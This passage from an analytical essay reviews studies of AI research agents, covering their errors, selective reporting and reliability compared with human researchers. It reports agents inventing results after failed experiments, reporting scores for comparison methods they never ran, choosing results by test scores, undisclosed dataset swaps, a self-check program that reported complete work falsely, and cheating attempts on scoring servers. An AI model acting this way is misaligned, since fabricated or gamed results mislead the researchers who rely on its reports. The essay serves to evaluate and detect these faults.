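The team invented a task so that the systems' language models could not have seen it in training. Each example is a row of coloured shapes. A hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red", determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject".

To test how the systems choose data, the team offered each one 20 datasets of varying difficulty and told it to use four. The datasets had random names, but in some runs each was listed with the best score so far, which was higher for easier datasets. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty groups when it could see those scores, and 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list in 82% of its runs. This is a poor way to choose, but it doesn't favour high scores, since the list was in random order.

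To test for leakage, the team flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the test labels had leaked. Neither system had this problem in 20 runs. But The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up a new dataset in five of its runs, and in four of those it reported accuracies of 97% to 100%. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs. The papers did not always disclose the change, so a reader could mistake a near-perfect score on invented data for a score on the real test.

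For the third fault, the team defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy and mislabelled some test examples so that one measure looked worse. Neither system consistently reported the measure that looked better. When the instructions listed the shape-based measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including ten in which it looked worse. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used others instead.

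Both systems clearly had the fourth fault. Each one scores several candidate experiments and picks the best to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave the systems sets of five candidates that ranked the same way on training, validation and test data, then reversed the test scores. They changed nothing else, so a system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices.

| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
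|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The experiment shows that test scores influence what the systems choose, but not how much this inflates the results in their papers.

### Why the finished paper is not enough

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows how often the model was right.

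| Fault | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy test data | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The paper alone was almost useless for finding errors because it describes only the experiment that the system selected. The logs also record the experiments that the system left out, and the code shows how it divided the data.

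Part of the gap comes from how the team built the test. Leakage was rare in the systems' own work, so the team added it by altering the code and logs of existing projects. If the team left the papers unchanged, the papers contained no trace of the leak. The test is still fairly realistic, since the civil war papers showed no sign of their leaks either.

Even with logs and code, the model found 78% of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one paper in ten had a particular fault, only about 22% of the flagged papers would have it. This accuracy is good enough to choose which papers a person should examine, but not to reject papers automatically. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Ding and colleagues also want reviewers to inspect how a system selects its results.

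### Invented results and the 59% figure

The faults described so far mostly involve experiments that a system did run, but other tests found results that did not come from any valid experiment. MLR-Bench (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) has agents develop ideas, run experiments and write papers on 201 topics from machine learning workshops. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites it as finding fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of its coding-agent tasks. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes the figure as 80% of the cases that Chen, Xiong and colleagues inspected. Under either description, the 80% isn't a fabrication rate, because a result can be invalid even if the agent ran the experiment.

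Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026), in *MLReplicate*, gave six research systems information about eight award-winning papers from ICML 2025 and had each system write its own paper on every topic. Three of the 48 attempts produced nothing, and eight of the 45 resulting manuscripts were too short to review. Automated reviewers accepted ten of the remaining 37, and three human experts then read each of the ten.

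The human reviewers were much less favourable, and their average scores for every system fell between borderline reject and reject. They also answered a yes-or-no question about whether they had noticed "hallucinations", which the team describes as fabricated or unsupported claims. This is the source of the 59% figure, but Gaddipati and colleagues describe it in three ways:

- The abstract applies it to "accepted automated reviews".
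- The introduction applies it to automated acceptances.
- The results section applies it to the human evaluations.

The 59% figure makes sense only as a share of evaluations, as in the results section, because a share of the ten accepted papers can't be 59%. With three evaluations of each paper, there should have been 30 evaluations, although 59% doesn't quite fit that total either, since 17 would be 57% and 18 would be 60%. If the true count was 17 or 18, at least one reviewer noticed a problem in between six and ten of the papers.

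The reviewers may also have missed many problems. One of the systems, CycleResearcher, writes papers without running any experiments, so any experimental results in them must be invented. Yet reviewers noticed fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their evaluations of its papers, the lowest rate for any system. The invented results may have escaped notice because CycleResearcher writes more fluently than the other systems. AI Researcher, by contrast, left placeholders where names of datasets and measures should have been, and reviewers noticed problems in every evaluation.

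MLReplicate came out in 2026, but most of its systems ran on GPT-4o or o3-mini, which were old by then. Its results are better evidence about early research systems than about current ones.

### ResearchArena

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents in ResearchArena, a set-up that gives them only brief guidelines. Claude Code (using Claude Opus 4.6), Codex (using GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (using Kimi K2.5) each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in total. Members of the team then compared every paper with its code and results.

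| Share of papers with the problem | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper does not match its code or results | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| False references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments too limited | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 21% | 18% | 33% |

Zhang and colleagues label the first two rows "fabricated results", but both include milder problems. The first row also includes papers that state a hyperparameter that doesn't match the code, and the second includes papers that cite a real work with the wrong details. Some cases were clearly fabrication. Kimi Code invented results and reported scores for comparison methods it had never run, and Claude Code sometimes made up results after an experiment failed.

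Codex had the fewest mismatches, perhaps partly because it attempted less. It planned an average of 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 13.2 for Kimi Code, and it often called its papers pilot studies. Calling them that is more honest than inventing the missing results, but many of the papers had too little evidence to establish much.

More computing power didn't help. When the team gave Codex eight H100s and repeated the eight topics that needed graphics cards, its average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. All three agents also tended to compare their methods with older ones, even when their papers cited newer ones. Human researchers often make the same kind of weak comparison.

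### Good engineering and poor reasoning

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central research questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the language model and a separate budget for graphics cards. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work.

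The agent handled nearly all the engineering. It repaired faulty GPU setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix a bug in the software that ran it, and they extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. The reviewers gave the papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

They objected mainly to the reasoning and the choice of experiments. In the project on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". In the other project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both projects relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data.

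The agent could ask another copy of the model to review its drafts, and in fifteen rounds that reviewer never recommended acceptance. The reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human experts but mixed them with minor ones. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs and code and found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make the conclusions of its final papers more compelling. In five cases, one of the main agent's helpers invented or misreported a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check its helpers and caught all five. Seven of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected it to cherry-pick results, but it dropped its more marketable claims when the evidence went against them.

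Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Several of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software, and many of the same problems appeared. The model also reported a negative result instead of inventing a positive one.

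### Whether better models fabricate less

The best evidence on errors in AI-written papers comes from Lee and colleagues, who gave older and newer models the same tasks. Scientists proposed follow-up studies to 15 papers in fields including quantum computing, materials science and scientific machine learning. Nine agents each carried out all 15 studies, and GPT-6 Astra checked the resulting 135 papers against their code and records. A paper failed the integrity check if it broke any one requirement, and 114 failed.

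The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers had each problem.

| Problem | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers contradict the records | 12 | 14 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Paper and code disagree | 15 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Paper claims work that was not done | 9 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent used held-out data during development | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
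| Failed the integrity check | 15 | 15 | 11 | 9 | 4 |

False reporting falls sharply in the newest models from both companies. The improvement isn't steady, since Opus 5 did no better overall than Opus 4.8. It also doesn't extend to every current model, since the other four agents (Claude Fable 5 and three open-weight models) failed on all 15 papers.

GPT-6 Astra judged its own papers here, which could have helped it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 recheck 30 of the papers. Claude passed 12 of them and GPT-6 Astra had passed six, so the pass rate depends heavily on the judge. But both judges found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's models, which suggests that favouritism doesn't fully explain those models' lead.

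The check was also very strict. Papers failed for claiming 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repeats when the agent had run nine. Each paper had to meet about 18 requirements on average. An agent with an independent 98% chance of meeting each requirement would still fail on about 30% of its papers.

Many of these failures may therefore be careless reporting rather than invention. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 211 reported results from these papers by hand and could not find proper support for 53. In 47 of these, the number appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else. For example, one paper reported the comparison method's score as the new method's, and another reported the result of a single run as an average of three. After adjusting for how they sampled the numbers, the team estimates that 81% of unsupported numbers are of this kind.

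That conclusion seems too confident, because the files contain so many numbers that an invented one would often match something by chance. When the team checked deliberately wrong values, each slightly different from a reported one, 88% also appeared somewhere in the files. In one paper, a multiplier of 1.57 matched only a record of a step taking 1.57 seconds. Some of the 47 are clearly mix-ups, but others could be inventions that happened to match.

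Opus 4.8's measured failure rate depends heavily on the set-up and on what counts as a failure. All 15 of its papers failed Lee and colleagues' check, but Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresentation in the two papers it wrote for them. Kirgis and colleagues told the main agent to check its helpers' work, which probably helped. They were also looking for attempts to mislead, while Lee and colleagues counted any mismatch. Such differences also mean that the fall from 80% in MLR-Bench to 4 failures in 15 for GPT-6 Astra can't be read as a single trend.

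None of the 135 papers met the scientists' standard, even those that reported their results honestly, and 83 missed the scientific targets. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58 of them. In one run, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to check that it had finished every experiment, but based the program on its own incomplete schedule. The program reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four planned experiments were missing.

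Selective reporting also persists, and Lee and colleagues' check may not catch much of it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, an October 2026 test by Epoch AI in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, even though their logs showed they were aware of it. Without the improper selection, little of the improvement remained.

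### Which faults people share

Most of these faults also appear in human research. People tune on the test set, let information leak into training, compare new methods with weak ones, draw overly broad conclusions and publish papers that don't match their code. Misreported numbers are common. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention an automatic check of psychology papers that found at least one inconsistent statistic in about half of them.

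Some AI systems have responded to a failed experiment by reporting numbers that no run produced, and CycleResearcher reports such numbers by design. An honest researcher may copy the wrong number or forget which run it came from, but a person who fills in a table for an experiment that never took place is committing fraud.

Choosing the best of several real runs usually inflates a score by a limited amount, but an invented score can be wrong by any amount and can support a method that has never worked.

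Invented numbers should be easier to catch than data leakage or unfair comparisons, because a rerun is unlikely to reproduce them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest having agents insert numbers into their papers directly from the result files instead of retyping them. This would prevent many invented and misplaced numbers, but an agent could still insert the best result from fifty runs on leaked data.

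## AI-run experiments inside Anthropic and OpenAI

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave nine agents an open research problem in alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The agents chose their own methods and experiments, but a separate server calculated their scores so that they couldn't invent the results.

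### A strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by having a weak language model teach a stronger one. Here the teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The teacher labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the agents had to find the best way to train the student without seeing the correct labels.

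The team scored each method by its performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

S is the trained student's score, W is the teacher's score, and C is the ceiling, the student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75 of the gap. This fraction is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and negative if it does worse.

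Random variation affects the score more when the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is small. In this invented example, each percentage point of accuracy changes the score by 0.05. If the gap were only five points, each point would change the score by 0.2, and the same random variation would move it four times as much.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work. With the invented numbers above, the researchers' student would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' student 79.4%. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

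The agents shared their findings and code, and each one started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these suggestions did worse. They soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under 0.69, almost three times the human result. A strict workflow also made the agents do worse.

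Many of the methods are easy to understand. The table shows five that the team describes in detail.

| Method | Main idea | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Look inside the student for a pattern that separates good answers from bad ones, and favour examples where it agrees with the teacher | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, correct the labels and retrain | 0.78 |
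| Overlap density | Keep the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student groups similar examples | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Train first on the labels the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Trust a label less if the student makes little progress in learning it | 0.62 |

The lowest of these scores is more than twice the human result. Some agents raised their scores without doing the intended task, and Anthropic disqualified those entries.

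### Unlimited submissions to the scoring server

The server kept the correct test labels away from the agents, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and use each score to decide what to keep and what to try next. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, because the agents had used the same data to choose their method.

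Choosing the luckiest of many equally good methods would explain only a small part of the lead, though. Suppose the test set had 2,000 questions and the teacher and ceiling were at 60% and 80%, as before. The standard error of a score would be about one percentage point, or 0.05 on the gap scale. By the earlier best-of-k calculation, the best of 1,000 equally good variants would score on average 3.24 standard errors above its true level. That would raise 0.23 to about 0.40, still far below 0.97.

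The calculation assumes that the agents tried all the variants independently and then picked one. But they could build new methods on earlier winners, so the effects of selection could accumulate. A separate set of chat examples, scored only once at the end, would give a more direct estimate of how much selection mattered.

The team considered limiting submissions but found that a limit prevented improper entries only if it was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully. This is a good argument against relying on a limit alone, but a limit can still reduce ordinary selection and works well alongside a final test that the agents can't repeat.

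### How the result held up

The team next applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, where the task was to judge whether answers were right and whether programs worked. It allowed new tuning but no changes to the methods. The best method from the chat task recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The coding score was about half the chat score but twice the human result.

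The other method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher in coding. Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the method relying heavily on what the student could do before training, since the student was much weaker at judging code than mathematics.

These results are good evidence that the best method was not merely fitted to the chat test questions, since such a method would have been unlikely to do so well on mathematics. The new tuning might have raised its scores a little, but it probably can't explain a score of 0.94 when most of the human-tuned methods scored around 0.2.

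The team tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and a different set of chat preferences. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the range of random variation.

According to the researchers' own account, this trial tested EM posterior, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task, not the method that scored 0.97. The trial therefore provides no direct evidence about whether the best method would work on a production model. Anthropic nevertheless describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the winning method.

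EM posterior uses the student's own preferences to correct the teacher's labels, and in this trial those preferences were too weak to correct much. The team measured them only by having the model choose between A and B, and suspects that a better measurement might have helped. That could be right, but people often explain failed results this way, and testing the explanation would take another trial.

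### Whether people overfit as much

Some of the agents' shortfall looks similar to failures in human research. The new optimisers described earlier lost most of their advantage on larger models, and several gains on the 2024 mathematics contest disappeared on the 2025 one. Human researchers also develop a method on the models and data they have, notice what works there and publish before anyone has tried it elsewhere.

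A method can do worse in a new setting because it was overfitted to the test questions or because it depends on particular models and data. Overfitting happens when repeated scoring favours a method that suits those exact questions by chance. The strong mathematics result suggests that this accounts for little of the best method's lead. The losses in coding and on Sonnet 4 are probably explained more by dependence, where a method uses something real that the new setting lacks, such as a student that already judges answers well.

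Neither problem is unique to AI, but the study can't establish whether agents are more prone to them than people. That would require having people develop methods on the same chat data, then testing the human and AI methods equally often on the production model. The AI methods' failure there would be little evidence of a problem specific to the agents if the human methods also gained nothing, but much more worrying if the human methods transferred well.

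The agents searched much faster than people can, so the reassuring ImageNet result may not apply to them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend developing methods on several datasets at once and then testing them on entirely new ones. They caution that a second test set for the same task isn't enough, even if its questions are harder or come from another source, because some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on such test sets.

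Automation makes it easier to account for selection, because agents' logs record failed attempts by default and the scoring server can count submissions.

### Whether the human comparison was fair

The comparison between 0.23 and 0.97 favoured the agents in several ways. The two people tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could also invent new ones. The agents started with the code for those methods from the people's week of work. They also worked for 800 hours, about seven times the 112 hours that two people would put in at eight hours a day for seven days.

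The agents are compared with a human score, and some of the people testing the agents produced that score. They had the usual incentive not to push it too high, though this doesn't mean they held back.

In a fairer test, outside researchers would be recruited to invent methods and would have the same access to the scoring server as the agents. The two sides could be matched by working hours or cost. Matching by cost would probably favour the agents, since an hour of a skilled researcher's time usually costs more than $22.

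Even so, the agents' lead is hard to dismiss. More time would probably have raised the human score, but that score would have had to more than quadruple to match the agents'. The study is strong evidence that agents can make fast progress on a problem with a clear automatic score, but most alignment problems have no such score, and Anthropic acknowledges that it chose this one partly because it does.

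### The follow-up on ten alignment failures

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a broader experiment, in which Claude trained models to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure. These included deception, violations of privacy and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude read earlier research, proposed methods and training data, trained a model and tested it, then repeated the process.

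For each failure, Claude could see scores on several public tests, typically three to five. Anthropic measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that each method closed. For example, a method that raises a model's score from 60 to 94 out of 100 closes 34 of the 40 missing points, or 85%. This measure resembles the performance gap recovered, but its ceiling is a perfect score instead of one that a trained model has reached.

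Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The experiment also had better safeguards than the April study:

- Anthropic kept some alignment tests hidden from Claude during the search.
- It used Petri, a tool that simulates long and difficult conversations, as a further test.
- It tried the methods on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones Claude had worked on.
- It rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.
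- A monitoring agent read each proposed method before Claude could run it.

The best methods still worked on the hidden tests, on Petri and on the larger models, so it is unlikely that the gains came mostly from choosing lucky scores on the public tests. These results are weaker evidence about behaviour in real use, because a hidden test of deception may resemble the public ones, and Anthropic checked only a limited set of general abilities. Anthropic also did not test whether the gains would last through a lot of further reinforcement learning.

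Anthropic had another copy of Claude look for cheating in about 1,600 records of the agents' work, and the copy found attempts in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to reveal such attempts in their written reasoning. If the copy caught only half the cases, the true rate would be about 5%.

The comparison with humans was again uneven. Anthropic gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to devise methods, but the researchers could not revise their methods after seeing results. On deception, Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. In one run, Claude made more than 150 attempts.

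The best human proposal did much better than that average. Anthropic reports that Claude's best method for deception performed 20% better than the best human one. If Claude's best method closed about 85% of the gap on the same tests, the best human proposal closed about 65% if "20% better" means percentage points, or 71% if it means a ratio. Claude's lead is then far smaller than 85% against 20%, and one round of feedback might have narrowed it further. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct contest, and sees it more as support for having Claude find promising methods that people then refine.

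This time Claude also had some success with a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. After more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Its best method needed just over 2,000 training examples.

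This result is better evidence than the April trial was that an agent's methods can work on a large model. But the agent was improving that model directly, so the result doesn't show that a method found on small models would transfer to a large one. The 65% also covers only the failures in the tests, and a company's usual alignment training has to deal with many others.

### How often OpenAI's agents finish a task

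In Anthropic's studies, agents worked on a few automatically scored problems. OpenAI has instead tried to measure how often agents succeed at the varied tasks its researchers give them each day. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI agent classified the outcomes of these tasks. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

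Success rates generally rose between January and July, but these figures include successful tasks that a person helped with. Over the last six months of the data, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

OpenAI published a second report on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents succeeded without human intervention.

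| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied widely by type of task. From the start of August to 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users.

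The rise since March is large, but OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. For example, suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to 80% of the total, the rate rises to 68% without any improvement in the agents. Such a shift may explain part of the rise, since OpenAI's September figures show a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor runs. Better models probably explain part of it too.

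Leaving out uncertain outcomes can also shift the success rate. If the classifier can't label 30 of 100 tasks and labels 32 of the other 70 as successes, the reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. This example illustrates the problem with OpenAI's September method. It doesn't estimate the error in the November figures, because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports.

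The classifier can also make mistakes, and RECLAIM showed how much a success rate can depend on the judge. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and says task success is complex to measure and validate.

### Why a finished task may not produce a correct finding

An agent can succeed at its task and still report a false conclusion. Suppose a researcher tells an agent to train two models and report which is better. The agent trains both, measures them correctly and reports that the new method leads by three points. That conclusion may be false if the researcher supplied a badly tuned comparison method or a test set with a leak.

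Many research tasks don't produce a finding. An agent that spots a stalled training run or repairs a broken program has done useful work, but it hasn't shown that one method is better than another. A high success rate on such tasks indicates that agents can take over much of the work around an experiment, but it is weaker evidence that they would choose the right experiment or interpret it well.

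Researchers at OpenAI seem to see a similar difference. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that those interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

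A failed task doesn't necessarily lead to a false finding. If the agent's program crashes, the researcher will usually notice and try again, which takes time but leaves no error in the results. The 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents did not complete unaided is therefore not an error rate for research. It is more dangerous when the agent appears to succeed and the researcher accepts a wrong answer.

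On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three finished manuscripts the model had produced, because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

Measures of research speed have the same limitation. The Rundown AI also describes an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Faster improvement is some evidence that many of the findings behind it were sound, since false findings would rarely produce better models. But a laboratory could progress quickly while accepting many false findings if it also found enough true ones.

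To estimate how often AI-run experiments mislead a laboratory, someone would have to repeat a random sample of those whose findings it had accepted, with new data and fair comparisons where possible. Doing the same for experiments run by people would give a human rate for comparison.

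## The error rates AI-run experiments have to beat

Human error rates come mostly from studies of published papers, because no one has yet repeated random samples of experiments by people and by agents. The table lists the main rates beside the nearest figure for AI.

| Measure | Who or what did the checking | Human rate | Nearest AI rate | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers replicated with new code | Raff for the human rate, an AI auditor for the agents | 63.5% of 255 papers | 15% of 33 papers (best RECLAIM agent) | No. The papers, time limits and pass rules differ |
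| Papers replicated with the authors' code | Two research teams, and the same AI auditor | 5 of 7 papers in one study, 2 of 8 in another | 41% of 34 papers (best RECLAIM agent) | Roughly, but the human samples are tiny |
| Marks earned for rebuilding a paper | PaperBench graders | 41% | 27% (o1) | Nearly, but the human score is the best of three attempts, and o1 is an old model |
| New methods that well-tuned simple ones could beat | Researchers who tuned the simple methods | 11 of 12 recommender methods | None | No |
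| Papers with a weak comparison method | Researchers who read the papers | 60 of 76 papers on fluid equations | None | No |
| Papers with leakage | Reviewers in 20 surveys of particular fields | 55% of 1,014 papers | 11 of 75 papers by five agents used held-out data during development | No. The AI check covered only one kind of leak |
| Mistakes in the text | A GPT-5 checker | 4.66 flags per paper, about 83% of them real | None | No |
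| Mismatches between paper and code | A language model for the human papers, researchers for the AI ones | Median of 7 per paper with code | 5% to 77% of papers, depending on the agent | No. One study counts mismatches and the other counts papers |
| Gap recovered in Anthropic's weak-to-strong task | An automatic scoring server | 0.23 | 0.97 | Partly. The agents had about seven times as many hours |

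There is no single human error rate to beat, and averaging these figures would be meaningless because they count different faults. A paper can replicate from scratch and still have a data leak, a weak baseline and a misstated setting.

Even one study can produce two rates, depending on which papers are counted. In SAI's repeats of ICML papers, 34 papers had more than 40% of their claims confirmed. Huxiu gives this as 34 of 105 papers (32%). Another Chinese news report, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), counts only the 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims (37%).

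Which row to use depends on the decision. The rates for replication with the authors' code help in interpreting an agent's failed replication. The best RECLAIM agent failed on 59% of the papers whose authors had released everything, so one failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper. The rates for weak comparison methods and leakage apply when an agent claims to have improved on an existing method. An editor deciding how closely to check a manuscript needs the rates for mistakes in the text and mismatches with the code. A laboratory whose problem has an automatic score can use the weak-to-strong result, with some allowance for the extra hours.

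Matching a human rate isn't always good enough. An agent that used a weak comparison method in 79% of its papers would match the human rate in papers on fluid equations, but its claims would be of little use. Several of the human rates also come from fields where researchers already suspected problems, so they may be too easy to beat. The fairest comparison is with the people who would otherwise do the work. A laboratory's own staff need to know whether a method works, so they may be more careful than authors who need a paper accepted. Only the weak-to-strong score comes from such staff.

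### Equal error per result

The simplest standard is that an AI-run experiment should be wrong no more often than one run by a person. This breaks down when agents run many more experiments. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people produce 100 results and 30% are faulty, which makes 30 bad results. At the same rate, agents that produce 1,000 results add 300 bad ones. To add no more than 30, they need an error rate of 3%:

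highest acceptable AI rate = human rate × human results / AI results

For some purposes 3% is too strict. At a 30% error rate, the 1,000 AI results would include 700 sound ones, compared with 70 from the people, and a reader who picks one result at random would face the same 30% risk of error with either set.

The total number of bad results matters when each one does its own damage, for example by leading another team to pursue an idea that doesn't work, or when people have limited time for checking. If 30% of results are bad and a team can check only 50, it misses 15 bad results in 100 experiments and 285 in 1,000, even if it catches every fault in the results it checks.

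### Equal reliability of positive findings

Readers mostly see reports that something worked, so another standard is the share of positive findings that are true. This depends on how good the ideas are as well as how accurate the experiments are. Let π be the share of tested ideas that are true, *w* the chance that an experiment detects a true one (its power), and α the chance that a false idea gives a positive result anyway. Then

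share of positive findings that are true = πw / (πw + (1 − π)α)

If 100 of 1,000 ideas are true and the experiments have 80% power, 80 of the true ideas give positive results. At a 5% false positive rate, 45 of the 900 false ideas also give positive results, so 80 of the 125 positive findings (64%) are true. If the false positive rate rises to 20%, the false ideas produce 180 positives, and only 80 of the 260 positive findings (31%) are true. These inputs are again illustrative, as are the inputs in the table, which keeps power at 80%.

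| Share of ideas that are true | True positives at a 5% false positive rate | True positives at a 20% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 17% |
| 10% | 64% | 31% |
| 30% | 87% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 80% |

An agent with a 20% false positive rate can be about as reliable as a researcher with a 5% rate, if 30% of the agent's ideas are true and only 10% of the researcher's are. At the moment, though, an agent's ideas are probably true less often than a researcher's, since agents can generate ideas with very little effort. If only 5% of an agent's ideas are true, its false positive rate has to be about 2.4% for 64% of its positive findings to be true, the same share as the researcher's.

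Selective reporting can explain the whole difference between the two columns. If each variant of a useless method has an independent 5% chance of looking good, there is a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that at least one of five variants will.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) gives an example measured from the logs of earlier agent runs. In one task, a speedrun, agents try to train a small language model faster than the record. In another, Chip-Bench, they improve a hardware design that a hidden grader scores. A result counts as a true improvement if it beats the run's previous best.

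| The agent's own reading of the result | True improvements, speedrun | True improvements, Chip-Bench | Used in a later experiment, speedrun | Used in a later experiment, Chip-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| No verdict | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

In the speedrun, the agents' verdicts were informative, but true improvements were so rare that most claimed improvements were still false. In Chip-Bench, true improvements were more common, but the verdicts were nearly worthless, because results with no verdict were true improvements slightly more often than results the agents had called improvements.

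These are steps in a search, not published findings, and a search can succeed despite many false leads if a final test removes them. But agents in the speedrun built on 91% of their supposed improvements, so most of that later work started from a gain that didn't exist.

### Equal performance on the same task

The cleanest standard is a blind comparison of AI-run and human-run experiments on the same task, under the same checks. This avoids having to guess how many of the ideas were true, and a strict grader is equally strict with both.

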